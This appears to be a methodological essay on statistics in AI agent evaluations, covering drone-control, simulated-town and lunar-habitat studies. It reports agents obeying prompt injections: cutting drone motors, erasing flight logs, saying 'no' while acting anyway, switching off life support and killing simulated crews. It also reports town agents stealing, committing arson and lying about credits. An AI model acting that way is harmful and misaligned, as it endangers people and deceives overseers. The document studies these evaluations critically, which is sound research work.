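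| Core, PX4 | 11 models, 8 missions, 5 flights each | 429 |
| Hospital search with a map service (Mission 6) | 11 models, 5 flights each | 51 |
| Long survey (Mission 10) | 11 models, 1 flight each | 9 |
| Models reached through a reseller | 7 models, each mission once | 63 |
| Small models on a laptop | 3 models, each mission once | 24 |
| Real aircraft | 6 models, 2 quadcopters | 27 |

Ramos-Silva and Burke never pool the smaller campaigns with the core. They run no significance tests because each cell has only five trials, and they say that the ordering of models describes only these trials.

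The paper rightly presents the real flights as demonstrations. In one, models from five providers each had to roll an imaginary die, fly one metre in the direction it gave, and land. All ten combinations of model and aircraft succeeded, but the team made twenty attempts, between one and four per combination, and a sixth model needed five. The flights show that each of these models can do the task, but ten out of ten is not a success rate because it counts combinations, not attempts.

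### Eleven equal models in one column

The main result is a grid with a row for each model and a column for each mission. Suppose all eleven models had the same underlying success rate of 80% on some mission. The binomial distribution then gives the results to expect in that column.

| Passes out of five | Chance for one model | Expected number among eleven models |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 3.6 |
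| 4 | 41% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 20% | 2.3 |
| 2 or fewer | 6% | 0.6 |

Three or four models would have a perfect score. In 48% of such columns, at least one model would pass at most two of its five flights, and another model in the column would nearly always have a perfect score. A reader who saw several models at 100% and one at 40% would probably look for a reason for the difference.

Eleven models form 55 pairs, and readers notice the pair that differs most. If every model had a pass rate of 80% on every mission, a given pair would differ by four or more passes, the gap that Fisher's test requires for significance at this size, less than once in 200 comparisons. But the chance of such a gap among the 55 pairs in a column would be 7%, and across the core's sixteen columns, eight for each autopilot, it would be 69%. A threshold corrected for the 55 comparisons in one column would remove these false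 alarms, but with five trials per cell, even 5 against 0 would not be significant.

Most of the real columns are easier than this, since the models pass the take-off, waypoint, survey and parameter missions nearly every time. Luck is harder to recognise in these columns. If eleven equally good models each pass 97% of their flights, nine or ten will typically pass all five, and one or two will fail at least once. Each column will then seem to have its weak models, even though they failed by chance.

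Some of the five-flight results are too extreme to be explained by chance. In Mission 4 on PX4, three models passed all five trials and three passed none. A model with a true pass rate of 80% would fail all five flights in only one of every 3,125 sets. Something other than chance made those flights fail, but it was often not the model.

### Thirty trials instead of five

Together, the six routine missions give each model up to 30 trials per autopilot. The eleven models passed between 75.9% and 100% of trials on ArduPilot and between 60.0% and 100% on PX4. With 30 trials each, Fisher's test can distinguish a perfect record from one with six failures (p = 0.02), a gap of 20 percentage points. The weakest model, Grok 4.20 with reasoning off, failed seven of 29 trials on ArduPilot and 12 of 30 on PX4, so it really is behind the leaders on these missions.

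Models next to each other in the ranking still can't be told apart. The paper counts eight models that pass at least 90% of their routine trials on ArduPilot. Claude Haiku 4.5 makes the group with 27 of 30 trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite misses it with 26 of 29, but their Wilson intervals are almost the same, roughly 74% to 96%. A model with an underlying pass rate of 85% would pass at least 27 of 30 trials about a third of the time, and a model with a rate of exactly 90% would pass fewer than 27 about as often.

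A total also hides where the failures are. One model with 25 passes out of 30 may pass every flight on five missions and fail every flight on the sixth, while another with the same total fails occasionally on all six. An operator can avoid the first model's failures by not assigning it that mission, but the second model could fail on any flight. Mixed results are common elsewhere too. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark based on scientific software, 28% of model–task pairs had both a success and a failure in their first three attempts. Partial pooling is a compromise between estimating each mission's pass rate from its five flights alone, which is noisy, and reporting only the total, which hides differences between missions.

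The results also depend on the choice of missions. When Ramos-Silva and Burke include the two safety missions, every model gains a perfect score on Mission 8, because a trial passes whether the model declines the order or the server refuses the command. If a model passes all forty trials on an autopilot, ten of those passes are for dangerous actions that did not happen. As with coding tasks, repeating the same missions does not show how a model would do on others. If a model's underlying pass rate varies between missions with a standard deviation of 20 points, its average over six missions has a standard error of at least 8 points as an estimate for drone missions in general.

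### Flying only the failures again

All of this concerns random error, which differs from one trial to the next and shrinks as trials accumulate. A systematic error pushes the results in one direction every time. Suppose that a flawed procedure would settle on a rate $p$ if it ran forever, and that $p$ is too high or too low by an amount $b$. The average squared error of a rate computed from $n$ trials is then

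$$b^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

More trials shrink only the second term, the random part. With $p$ at 80% and a bias of 5 points, the two terms are equal at 64 trials. In a single cell of five trials, the random part is much larger than the bias. In a pass rate computed over all 863 core trials, the random part is below 1.4 points, so a bias of a few points matters more. Confidence intervals cover only the random part. Anthropic likewise notes that the effects of server resources come on top of the binomial interval.

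One such bias comes from repeating trials selectively. During the experiment Ramos-Silva and Burke found defects in their own server, repaired them and flew the affected cells again. They replaced only failed or interrupted trials, never a pass. If an agent's underlying rate is $p$ and each failure gets one more try, the expected reported rate is

$$p + (1-p)p = 1-(1-p)^2.$$

With a second try after each failure, an agent with a true success rate of $p$ = 80% records a success 96% of the time, and one with $p$ = 50% does so 75% of the time, even if nothing was repaired in between. The chance that the 80% agent shows a perfect five out of five rises from 33% to 82%. The figures in a grid built this way are labelled success rates but are close to pass@2, the chance of at least one success in two tries.

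The paper reports that 11 of 15 failed ArduPilot trials passed when repeated. On PX4, 49 trials had failed before a server repair. On the second try, 22 of these passed, 20 failed again, and seven have no valid repeat because they reached the limit of 90 turns (a turn is one exchange between model and server). Some of the new passes are surely due to the repair. Others are luck, because trials that passed can also change outcome when repeated. The team repeated 17 passing trials on PX4, and three failed. When only failed trials are repeated, chance can raise the number of passes but not lower it.

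The new passes add at most 2.5 points to the core pass rate on ArduPilot and 5.1 points on PX4. They can raise the rate of a single cell far more, and Ramos-Silva and Burke call the rates of the re-flown cells upper estimates. Leaving out unscored flights also raises the pass rate. Ten of the 55 flights of Mission 4 on PX4 have no score, so the reported result is 25 passes out of 45, or 56%. Counting the ten as failures would make it 45%.

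Measuring what a repair achieved requires comparing it with simply trying again. *VRL-Bench* (2026) makes this comparison for agents that operate web pages. With six attempts per task and no memory of earlier ones, agents solved 82.5% to 87.3% of small web tasks and 39% to 50% of tasks in a simulated shop. Three methods that had the agent write down lessons from its failures each failed to beat plain retrying in at least one of the six settings, although they looked like obvious improvements. The equivalent comparison in the drone experiment would have been to re-fly the failures on the old server as well. Re-flying every trial in the affected cells on the repaired server, including the passes, would also have avoided the bias.

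Repeating a flight is sometimes legitimate, for instance when a provider's service fails during it. The evaluation protocol in *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on training agents, allows a retry only when an infrastructure fault has spoiled the attempt. The retry uses the same task and model, and all retries stay on record. Agent errors, refusals and exhausted budgets count as failures. If a task stays unavailable, the evaluation counts as incomplete, so nobody can improve a score by dropping the task.

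### Changing the rules after the flights

Ramos-Silva and Burke also changed scoring and limits after trials had been flown. They list six changes that made passing easier. Two are the server repairs. The other four changed how close a drone must get to count as having arrived, the hospital mission's prompt, its geofence, and the limits on the long survey.

The change to the arrival distance is the easiest to defend. The scoring program first required the drone to come within 15 metres, but the server's own tool reported arrival at 20, so a model could fail just by relying on the tool. Raising the limit to 20 metres reduced the number of failures from 127 to 124 among the 1,037 scored trials.

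Other changes had larger effects. One of nine long surveys passed at first, and three did after the team raised the limits on turns and cost. In the hospital mission, failures fell from 27 to 14 after the team repaired three server defects. The team also scored six trials as failures because they hit the cost limit in flight, then decided to void later trials of this kind. If all the void and excluded trials that hit a limit counted as failures, the number of models at 90% or more on PX4 would fall from seven to six, or to five on a stricter count.

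Each change has a reason, and the paper reports the first results beside the final ones so that readers can judge. Still, the changes all favour the models, because researchers have more reason to investigate failures than passes. They sometimes find that a rule was too strict, but a rule that is too lenient can go unnoticed for much longer.

The Mission 1 prompt includes an instruction to hold the drone steady at 20 metres for about ten seconds. The scoring program checked the altitude and the landing but not the time, and all 110 core trials passed. The holds lasted a median of 8.3 seconds and ranged from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds. Only 26 of the 110 were within two seconds of the requested ten.

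Scoring the hold changes the main result more than anything else in the paper. On the same flights, the number of models that pass at least 90% of the routine missions drops from eight to one on ArduPilot and from seven to three on PX4. Mission 1 supplies five of each model's 30 routine trials, and a model can fail only three of the 30 and stay at 90%. A model that passes every other trial therefore falls below 90% if it misjudges the hold time in four Mission 1 flights.

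More repeats of Mission 1 would have produced more passes without exposing the error, because its cause is the same in every flight. The models have no clock and no tool for waiting, so they can only let time pass by making another call, such as reading the position again. The length of a hold depends on how many calls a model makes and how long each one takes. Over ten trials per model, the median hold ran from 1.9 seconds for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 18.1 seconds for Claude Opus 5. Eleven perfect scores had hidden this nearly tenfold difference between models until somebody recorded the hold times.

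### When the failure is not the model's

The cells with no passes in Mission 4 on PX4 need a similar check. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a pass rate of 0% over many trials as a sign of a broken task or grader before concluding that a model is incapable. That advice applies here, because 13 of the PX4 failures trace to a defect in the part of the server that carries out mission plans. The server accepted the plan, reported that the mission had started and then did not fly it. In 11 of the 13 cases, the model's plan was correct.

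Ramos-Silva and Burke score these trials as failures because the drone did not fly the mission. This scoring is right for deciding whether to use the whole system but wrong for comparing models. A scripted controller, which flies missions without a language model, might have revealed the defect sooner if it had flown the same mission. Its version of Mission 4 had one leg of about 8 metres, while the prompt asked the models for an L-shape with 60-metre legs, so its success did not show that the server could fly the models' mission.

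Much larger evaluations have the same problem. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) re-examined the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking that runs the same models in different scaffolds. On airline customer-service tasks, a general-purpose scaffold scored 13 percentage points lower than one written for the benchmark. The grader ran only when a conversation ended in a particular way, and the general scaffold often ended its conversations differently, so the grader examined only 51% of that scaffold's trials. The system recorded the rest as failures. When Liu applied the benchmark's own rule to the ungraded trials, the general scaffold's success rate across nine models rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed. Repeating the original evaluation would have reduced the uncertainty around the 13-point gap without correcting the grading error.

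Rescoring old trials can also introduce errors. Liu ran the official rescoring command of another benchmark, τ²-bench, on saved results. For four files, the command did not recognise the agent type and rebuilt the test without some of its tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the command still printed them as ordinary results. Liu recommends publishing the share of trials that the grader examined and, after any change to the grader, a list of the verdicts that changed.

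### The same order on two autopilots

The flights on the second autopilot are a check on whether luck produced the ordering of the models, since a lucky ordering would probably not recur in a second set of flights. Ramos-Silva and Burke ranked the eleven models on each autopilot by their pass rate over all eight missions. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when the orders are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.93.

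The correlation of 0.93 is good evidence that some models are better than others at these missions, but weak evidence about any particular pair. In an earlier version of the paper, five models tied at 100% on ArduPilot and six on PX4. If the same six models tied for first on both autopilots, and chance alone decided the order of the other five separately on each, the correlation would still average 0.89. So a value of 0.93 can come from little more than a split between a strong group and a weak one.

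Small changes in scoring also affect the correlation. It was 0.87 in the earlier version, which had 123 failures. The late-2026 version has 124 failures among the same number of scored trials because one Mission 9 trial was changed from a pass to a failure, and that change apparently accounts for the difference in correlation. The earlier version's correlation was 0.60 under a stricter rule for Mission 8, which gives credit only when the server refuses a command and not when the model declines.

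Rank correlations also don't reflect how high the scores are. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. After they repaired the tasks, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.958. In the drone study, Grok 4.20 with reasoning off is last on both autopilots, although its routine pass rate is 16 points lower on PX4. The two autopilots also share the prompts, the server and the scoring program. An error in any of these, such as the missing check on the hold time, affects both rankings and can make them agree more closely than they should.

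### Sixty-two refusals by the same piece of code

The drone stayed inside the geofence in all 110 core trials of Mission 8. In 48 of them, the model declined the order and sent no command. In the other 62, the model sent a command to leave the permitted area, and the server rejected every one.

A binomial model describes this result poorly. It would treat the result as 62 independent draws and put a 95% upper limit of 4.7% on the geofence's failure rate, which would be worrying for a safety device. But the geofence is a deterministic check in which a few lines of code compare the requested position with the boundary, and the same inputs give the same answer every time. All the models were responding to a request for the same distant point, so there was hardly any chance variation to average out, and each refusal after the first added little information.

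For commands like these, the evidence is therefore stronger than 62 trials would suggest, but it is weaker for all others. Repeating Mission 8 would not uncover a mistake in how the code handles a point close to the boundary, or a plan with a single waypoint outside it, so varied tests are more useful here than repeated ones. Ramos-Silva and Burke wrote 29 cases of misuse, including whole plans that cross the boundary, and the server handled all 29 as specified. They caution that they wrote both the tests and the server. They also note that the fence is two-dimensional, that they have no proof for all inputs, and that a command from another program can reach the autopilot without passing through the server.

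Code can also be consistent and still inadequate. The server asks for confirmation before destructive commands, which stops accidental calls, but this did not stop a model from deliberately carrying out the injected order. In one trial, GPT-5.2 refused the injected instructions in words but then used an emergency stop that cuts the motors. That tool needed no confirmation at the time, although another tool with the same effect did. This gap has since been closed.

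The 48 trials in which a model declined depend on the model's choices, which vary from run to run and may change with the next release. But the server's check would remain in place whichever model sent the command.

### Reasoning on and reasoning off

Mission 9 produced the clearest difference between two entries in the grid. Grok 4.20 carried out the injected command to cut the motors in all ten core trials with reasoning off, five on each autopilot, and in none of ten with reasoning on. The simulated drone was on the ground and disarmed each time the motors were cut, so it did not fall, but the model should have refused the command.

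Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.00001. With the two autopilots combined, the core contains 440 pairs of entries on the same mission, and the result would remain significant after a correction for all of them. The Wilson intervals are 72% to 100% with reasoning off and 0% to 28% with it on. The problems with the re-flown cells don't plausibly explain the result. Luck in a few retries cannot turn a small difference into ten against none, and the verdict depends on a command in the server's log rather than on a chosen distance or time limit.

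The ten trials measure the response to one injected text, so they cannot show how either setting would respond to other attacks. They also do not show that reasoning protects models in general, since they cover a single model with two settings. In the earlier version of the paper, Ramos-Silva and Burke call the result an observation about these two configurations. Over all eight missions, Grok 4.20's two settings took the bottom two places on both autopilots, so reasoning did not make it a good pilot either.

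Some rates are much less certain than others within these ten trials. With reasoning off, the model also erased the flight logs in six of the ten, which is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from 31% to 83%.

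## Simulated towns of agents: one world per model is one trial

Each drone flight was a separate simulation, so a crash in one could not affect the next, but agents in a simulated society share a world and act on one another. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days to see what kind of society they would form. They ran one town for each of four models and a fifth that mixed the four models.

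The town has more than 40 locations, and the agents have more than 120 tools for talking, paying each other, publishing and voting. An agent loses energy constantly and dies when it runs out. Recharging costs credits, which agents earn by pitching for grants that the others vote on. Proposals pass with 70% approval and can remove an agent. The rules forbid violence, theft and arson, but the agents have tools for all three. Every town had the same rules and the same ten characters, each with a role such as risk researcher or conflict mediator. The crime totals below come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the announcement by Emergence AI, which ran the experiment.

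| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | 183 |

Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each configuration several times and saw the same overall pattern each time. But they publish only one "representative" run per town, so the public evidence is one town per model. They don't give the number of other runs or their results. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, who later rebuilt the town, put the total at five runs in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026).

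Akkil and colleagues say that they make no statistical claims about model rankings, but they are less careful when they define the crime indicator, where they attribute a high count under identical rules to the model and not to the environment. In its announcement, Emergence AI describes a fundamental trade-off between creativity and stability, because the town with the richest conversation (Gemini's) was also the most violent. If the two traits were unrelated, the town with the richest conversation would still be the most violent of the five one time in five.

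The press went further. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, wrote for Fortune under a headline that called Claude "the safest". Below the headline of Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* is a prediction that societal collapse would follow if Grok ruled the world. Neither article mentions that the figures come from one run chosen out of several. The OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary that credits Gemini with maintaining order, although Gemini's town had the most crimes. (The OECD adds that such entries do not represent its official views.)

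Which town was "safest" also depends on what one counts. Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' statements against the credit records and confirmed 18 cases in the Claude town of agents claiming to be poor while holding credits. That was more than in any other town, though the Grok agents had only four days in which to make such claims.

### Ten agents, one outcome

In the table, all ten Grok agents died and none of the ten Claude agents did. Fisher's test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.00001, but it assumes that each agent lived or died independently of its neighbours. Agents in the same town are not independent, and one early quarrel can decide what happens to all ten. An agent that loses its credits to a thief may be unable to recharge and may steal in turn, and arson destroys a building that everyone uses.

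The unit of replication is the smallest thing that an experimenter assigns to a condition separately and whose outcome does not affect the others. Emergence AI assigned a model to a whole town, so the unit is the town and each model has one trial. Comparing a model whose one town collapsed with a model whose one town did not gives a p-value of 1.

Counting agents instead of towns can make a test raise a false alarm 50% of the time when it should do so at most 5% of the time. Suppose the model makes no difference, and every town has an even chance of ending with all ten agents alive or all ten dead. Two towns will then end differently half the time. Whenever they do, a researcher who counts agents will find ten survivors against none and report a p-value of 0.00001.

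The false alarm rate stays high even if agents in the same town don't all share the same fate. If each agent survives with a probability of 90% in a good town and 10% in a bad one, the rate is still about 48%. The researcher needs more towns, not more agents in each, because more agents would only show more precisely which kind of town it was. If Emergence AI ran four Grok towns and four Claude towns, and each ended like the published town for its model, the p-value with towns as the unit would be 0.03. With three of each, it would be 0.10. Publishing the outcome of every run could therefore turn the contrast into real evidence.

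The same mistake is possible with actions. Akkil and colleagues report that Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in the all-Grok town but in only 0.4% (10 of 2,277) in the mixed town. They consider the difference consistent with better-behaved neighbours restraining the Grok agents. Each percentage comes from a single town, so the thousands of actions make the comparison look more precise than it is. Grok also played all ten characters in the all-Grok town but only three of them in the mixed town, so the two percentages describe different sets of agents.

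Their evidence for influence in the other direction is thinner. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town and three in the mixed one, out of 8,168 actions, and Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. All three crimes were the work of one agent, Kade, whose role tells it to take risks that other agents avoid. Among the three Gemini agents in the same town, two committed 114 and 102 crimes and the third committed three. (These figures are from a breakdown by agent that adds up to 237 crimes, fewer than the 352 in the announcement.)

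The Grok town shows that ten agents running Grok 4.1 Fast can all die within four days under these rules. It does not show that Grok is more prone to collapse than Claude, because one trial of each is compatible with almost any pair of underlying collapse rates. The models may well differ, and the unpublished runs may show it, but nobody outside the company can check. Hyland-Wood and colleagues examined the published logs and concluded that the agents appear to have died from lack of energy, not from crime, so the popular story that crime destroyed the town is doubtful.

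### The same town, run again

Hyland-Wood and colleagues studied whether software can enforce rules at the point where one agent acts on another. Emergence AI has not released the program that runs its town, so the team built a smaller version from the published prompts, characters and logs. This version has ten agents, all using a Grok model, with 39 tools and 25 places, and runs for two or three simulated days. The team ran three towns per condition in the first study and five in most conditions of the later ones, for 79 main runs in total, plus 16 pilots. They fixed each study's hypotheses before its first main run and report every run. These precautions are especially important because the team designed the enforcement system it was testing.

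The first study shows how a single run can mislead. In the condition with no enforcement, one of the three towns had 33 crimes and ended with seven agents alive. The other two had four crimes between them and collapsed, which the team defines as having fewer than five survivors. A researcher who ran only one town could have reported either a violent society that survived or a fairly peaceful one that died out, depending on which town it was.

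In the second study, agents could report crimes at a police station, and a proven report brought a penalty for the offender. The team compared two kinds of proof. With witness reports, success was random, with probabilities taken from Australian police statistics. With a signed record of every action, any report that matched a real crime succeeded. The table shows the number of crimes in each town, with five towns per condition.

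| Proof | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 | Town 4 | Town 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness reports | 21 | 68 | 46 | 67 | 65 | 267 |
| Signed record | 123 | 89 | 13 | 33 | 2 | 260 |

The signed-record towns ran under identical rules, but their crime counts ranged from 2 to 123. The standard deviation between those towns was 52, compared with the roughly 7 we would expect if crimes were independent events with the same average in every town.

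The two conditions differ by an average of 1.4 crimes per town. With the town as the unit of analysis, the 95% margin is about 63 crimes per town either way, so this experiment would probably miss the effect even if signed records halved or doubled the crime rate. Treating all 527 crimes as independent events would shrink the margin to about 9, which would suggest that the two kinds of proof have much the same effect.

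### Effects that five towns can show

Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran no significance tests because they considered three to five runs per condition too few. Instead, they judged several hypotheses by counting pairs of towns. The towns in each pair shared a seed, a number that fixes the random choices of the town's software, although the model's choices still varied. In the second study, they predicted that the town with signed records would have fewer crimes in at least three of five pairs, and it did in exactly three. That prediction would come true half the time by chance alone.

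The third study let agents report crimes from anywhere. Towns with signed records had fewer crimes in four of five pairs, with 118 crimes compared with 154. Chance would produce a result at least that good 19% of the time. The team traces the reduction to agents other than the main offender. Those agents' crimes fell from 28 to 11. If those 39 crimes were independent, the p-value would be about 0.01, but a single feud in one town could account for much of the gap. The team also notes that agents in the signed-record towns read in their prompts that a reported crime is always proven, and this statement may itself have had an effect.

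Some effects were far larger than the variation between towns. When the software refused every criminal action, no crime took place in any of the eight towns of the first two studies, despite 124 attempts. This result follows from the code, as with the drone server's geofence, so running more towns would add little. The effect of refusal on a town's stability has to be tested statistically, and the first study was inconclusive. The team called a town stable if it avoided collapse, stayed within its limit on crime and was still voting on the last day. Two of the three towns with refusal were stable, compared with none of the three without it (p = 0.40). The third town with refusal collapsed even though no crime took place there.

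The other unmistakable pattern was that one character, the conflict mediator Anchor, committed most of the crimes: 827 of 917 in the second study and 233 of 272 in the third. Its role description, which the team took from Emergence World, includes an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" and suggests physical confrontations. A town's crime count therefore largely measured one agent's behaviour. The finding that penalties do not deter also rests mostly on Anchor, which received 54 of the 57 penalties in the third study and typically offended again within a simulated hour. This is good evidence about Anchor but very little evidence about how other agents respond to punishment.

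### When the original model is gone

Grok 4.1 Fast was no longer available when Hyland-Wood and colleagues began, so they used Grok 4.20 with reasoning off. They also changed the software, the length of the runs and the economy, so they rightly call their town a re-implementation rather than a replication.

Even if the two Grok towns behaved alike, that would not confirm the original result, because the team adjusted their town until it behaved like Emergence AI's. In their first two pilots every agent ran out of energy and died, so they added paid work. Before the second study they raised the rewards for crime until a town without enforcement produced at least ten crimes a day. They nevertheless write in their introduction that their experiments reproduced Emergence AI's results. If the results had differed, nobody could have known whether the model, the software or the rules were responsible.

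The new runs give a reason to doubt that collapse is a fixed trait of a model. Eight of the 21 towns in the first study collapsed. Before the second study, the team changed the economy so that forgetting to recharge would no longer kill agents that had credits. In the fourth study, which used the same model, none of the 20 towns collapsed. Those towns also ran for two days instead of three and had different enforcement, so the comparison is rough, but the rules of the economy probably matter a great deal.

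Only more runs of the original model can show whether a finding was a fluke, because runs of a newer model can show only whether the finding extends to that model. Once a company withdraws a model, the existing runs are the only evidence available. Emergence AI has released logs for its representative runs, and releasing logs for the other runs would do more to settle the question about Grok 4.1 Fast than any new experiment. Researchers planning such a study can include a model with downloadable weights, which others can still run after the hosted models are withdrawn.

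## A simulated lunar habitat: comparisons chosen after seeing the data

When Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the simulated town, they fixed each study's hypotheses before its first main run. Many researchers choose their comparisons only after seeing the results. Habdank (2026) did this in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* and states plainly that all the paper's statistical tests were chosen after the data came in.

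The agents run the life support of a simulated four-person lunar habitat for up to 24 four-hour shifts. From the seventh shift on, the agent receives a prompt injection designed to persuade it to switch the equipment off. In control trials, a message of the same form is designed only to persuade it to skip a redundant check. If agents give special weight to human life, they should refuse the lethal request more often than the harmless one. The agent's instructions describe the message channel in one of four ways: as trusted, as coming from a peer, as untrusted, or without any label.

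Habdank ran 893 trials on eleven models from three companies and kept 720 of them, typically six to twenty per condition. In 90 trials with the lethal request, the agent switched off life support at least once, and in 30 of these the whole crew died. No agent switched it off in 38 full-length trials without an attack. These results show that a message can make some agents switch off life support. The comparisons between requests, model families and model generations are harder to judge because they depend on how Habdank grouped the trials.

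### One test, many possible tests

A p-value depends partly on what the researcher would have done with other data. Suppose an analyst looks at two groups of trials and tests only the one with the larger difference. The analyst runs a single test, but would have tested the other group if luck had put the larger difference there. If neither group has a real difference, the chance of a false alarm is $1 - 0.95^2$, or 9.75%, instead of 5%. With ten groups to choose from, the chance is 40%.

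*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) calls this a multiple-comparisons problem without fishing. Let $y$ be the data and $\varphi$ all the choices in an analysis. A planned test is $T(y;\varphi)$, with $\varphi$ fixed in advance. Fishing means computing $T$ for many values of $\varphi$ and reporting the best result. Gelman and Loken focus on a third case, in which the researcher computes only $T(y;\varphi(y))$, a single test whose details depend on the data. The researcher can truthfully report running one analysis, and each choice may have seemed the only sensible one given the data.

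One of their examples is a study that found that women near peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink. A pattern in red alone, in pink alone, or in only one of the study's two samples would also have fitted the theory. When the American Statistical Association warned that p-values mean little unless readers know how many analyses the researchers ran, Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, replied that readers also need to know which analyses the researchers would have run on different data.

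Reasonable choices in analysis can reverse a conclusion. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, describe a project in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty of the teams found significant evidence of bias. The three researchers then had AI agents carry out about 5,000 complete analyses of three data sets, including that one. Even among the 3,303 analyses that passed an automated validity check, the agents reached opposite conclusions. The share of conclusions supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the prompt encouraged the agent to look for support than when it described the hypothesis as implausible. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) repeated one published study under 3,072 combinations of defensible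 choices. About a third of the combinations allowed at least one claim opposite to the original.

The classic warning about choosing groups comes from ISIS-2, a trial that gave aspirin or a placebo to some 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) describes how the researchers divided the patients by star sign, looked at all twelve signs, and combined the two with the least promising results.

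| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 |

Aspirin appeared useless for people born under Libra or Gemini, while for Capricorns it seemed to halve mortality. The researchers split the results by star sign to show how easily chance produces such patterns. With twelve groups of equal size and the same true benefit in each, at least one group will more likely than not show no benefit. Peto advises taking the overall result as the best guide to every subgroup and giving little weight to the subgroup's own figures. A split by model family or attack type is more likely to mislead than one by star sign, because it usually comes with a plausible explanation.

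### The choices open in the habitat

In the habitat study's most striking comparison, GPT-5.6 agents on the trusted channel complied with the lethal request more often than with the harmless one, the opposite of what we would expect if they had a special regard for life. Habdank counted compliance at four levels, with 17 trials per request.

| What counts as compliance | Lethal request | Harmless request | p-value |
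|---|---|---|---|
| Any shutdown command | 16 | 5 | 0.0002 |
| In force at the end of at least one shift | 13 | 5 | 0.015 |
| In force at the end of at least six shifts | 4 | 1 | 0.34 |
| In force at the end of the last shift | 1 | 3 | 0.60 |

(The harmless request has no equivalent of the first level, so that row repeats its count from the second.) The result ranges from overwhelming to slightly reversed, depending on the row. Each row is defensible as a measure. A single command shows that the attack got through, while only a lasting shutdown is likely to kill anyone. A reader who saw only one row in a paper would not know that the other three existed, but Habdank reports all four.

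GPT-5.6 also comes in three variants: Luna, Sol and Terra. At the second level, Luna complied with the lethal request in all five trials and with the harmless one in one of five (p = 0.048). For Sol the counts were three of six and none of six (p = 0.18), and for Terra five of six and four of six (p = 1). Pooling all three variants gives p = 0.015, pooling only Luna and Sol gives 0.008, and pooling only Sol and Terra gives 0.22. There are seven ways to pick one or more of the three variants and four levels of compliance, which makes 28 possible analyses. Nine of them are significant, all at the two most lenient levels.

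A significant effect in Luna and a non-significant one in Terra do not show that the effect differs between them. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, advises researchers to test the difference between groups directly. An exact test of whether the gap between the two requests differs between Luna and Terra gives a p-value of 0.31.

Merging trials that used different prompts can hide a large difference between them. Habdank wrote a longer version of the prompt to make the harmless control possible. On the trusted channel, life support was still off at the end of 15 of 16 GPT-5.6 trials with the original prompt, but only 1 of 17 with the longer one. Together they give 16 of 33, or 48%, which is far from the rate in either set. The prompt is not the only possible cause of the difference, because the two sets also used different attack scripts, and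 the original-prompt set contained only Luna.

Which trials to exclude is another choice. An automated reviewer, itself a configuration of Grok 4.7, removed 173 trials for technical reasons such as an incomplete run, and no human validated its decisions. Only 31 of those trials had received the attack. Habdank reports that restoring them would add five shutdowns for GPT-5.6, one for Grok 4.6 and none for any other model, so readers can see how much the exclusions matter. Restricting the data can also move a p-value across the usual 0.05 threshold. On the trusted channel, Grok 4.6 had given its first shutdown command by the eighth shift in seven of eight trials, and Grok 4.7 in one of six (p = 0.03). Without the Grok 4.6 trials that came through a secondary provider, its count is five of six and the p-value rises to 0.08.

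### Attacks chosen because they had worked

One choice affected the trials as well as their analysis. Before the main comparisons, Habdank screened several attack scripts, running each about twice per model. One script produced the only shutdown by a Grok agent, and another produced the only shutdown by a GPT-5.6 agent. Habdank then used the first script for the Grok and Claude models and the second for the GPT models.

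Two trials are a weak basis for such a choice, since a script with an underlying success rate of 30% fails both about half the time. Even perfect screening would have made it hard to compare model families. If Grok and GPT agents comply at different rates with different scripts, the difference could come from the model or the script. More trials would measure that difference more precisely but wouldn't separate the two causes.

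An earlier phase allows a fairer comparison because Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna were both tested on the same three scripts, though not with equal numbers of trials per script.

| Channel | Grok 4.6: shutdown at any time | GPT-5.6 Luna: shutdown at any time | Grok 4.6: still off at the end | GPT-5.6 Luna: still off at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 6 of 6 | 16 of 16 | 6 of 6 | 15 of 16 |
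| Peer | 7 of 18 | 10 of 19 | 7 of 18 | 5 of 19 |
| Untrusted | 0 of 15 | 4 of 17 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 17 |

On the peer channel, Luna gave the command more often, but Grok was more often still holding to it at the end. In the later trials with the longer prompt, Grok 4.6 gave the command more often, in 4 of 22 trials against 2 of 24 for GPT-5.6. None of these differences is close to significant, so the data do not show which family is more vulnerable on this channel. The later counts also include the screening trials, which used several scripts, so they do not describe a single experimental condition for each model.

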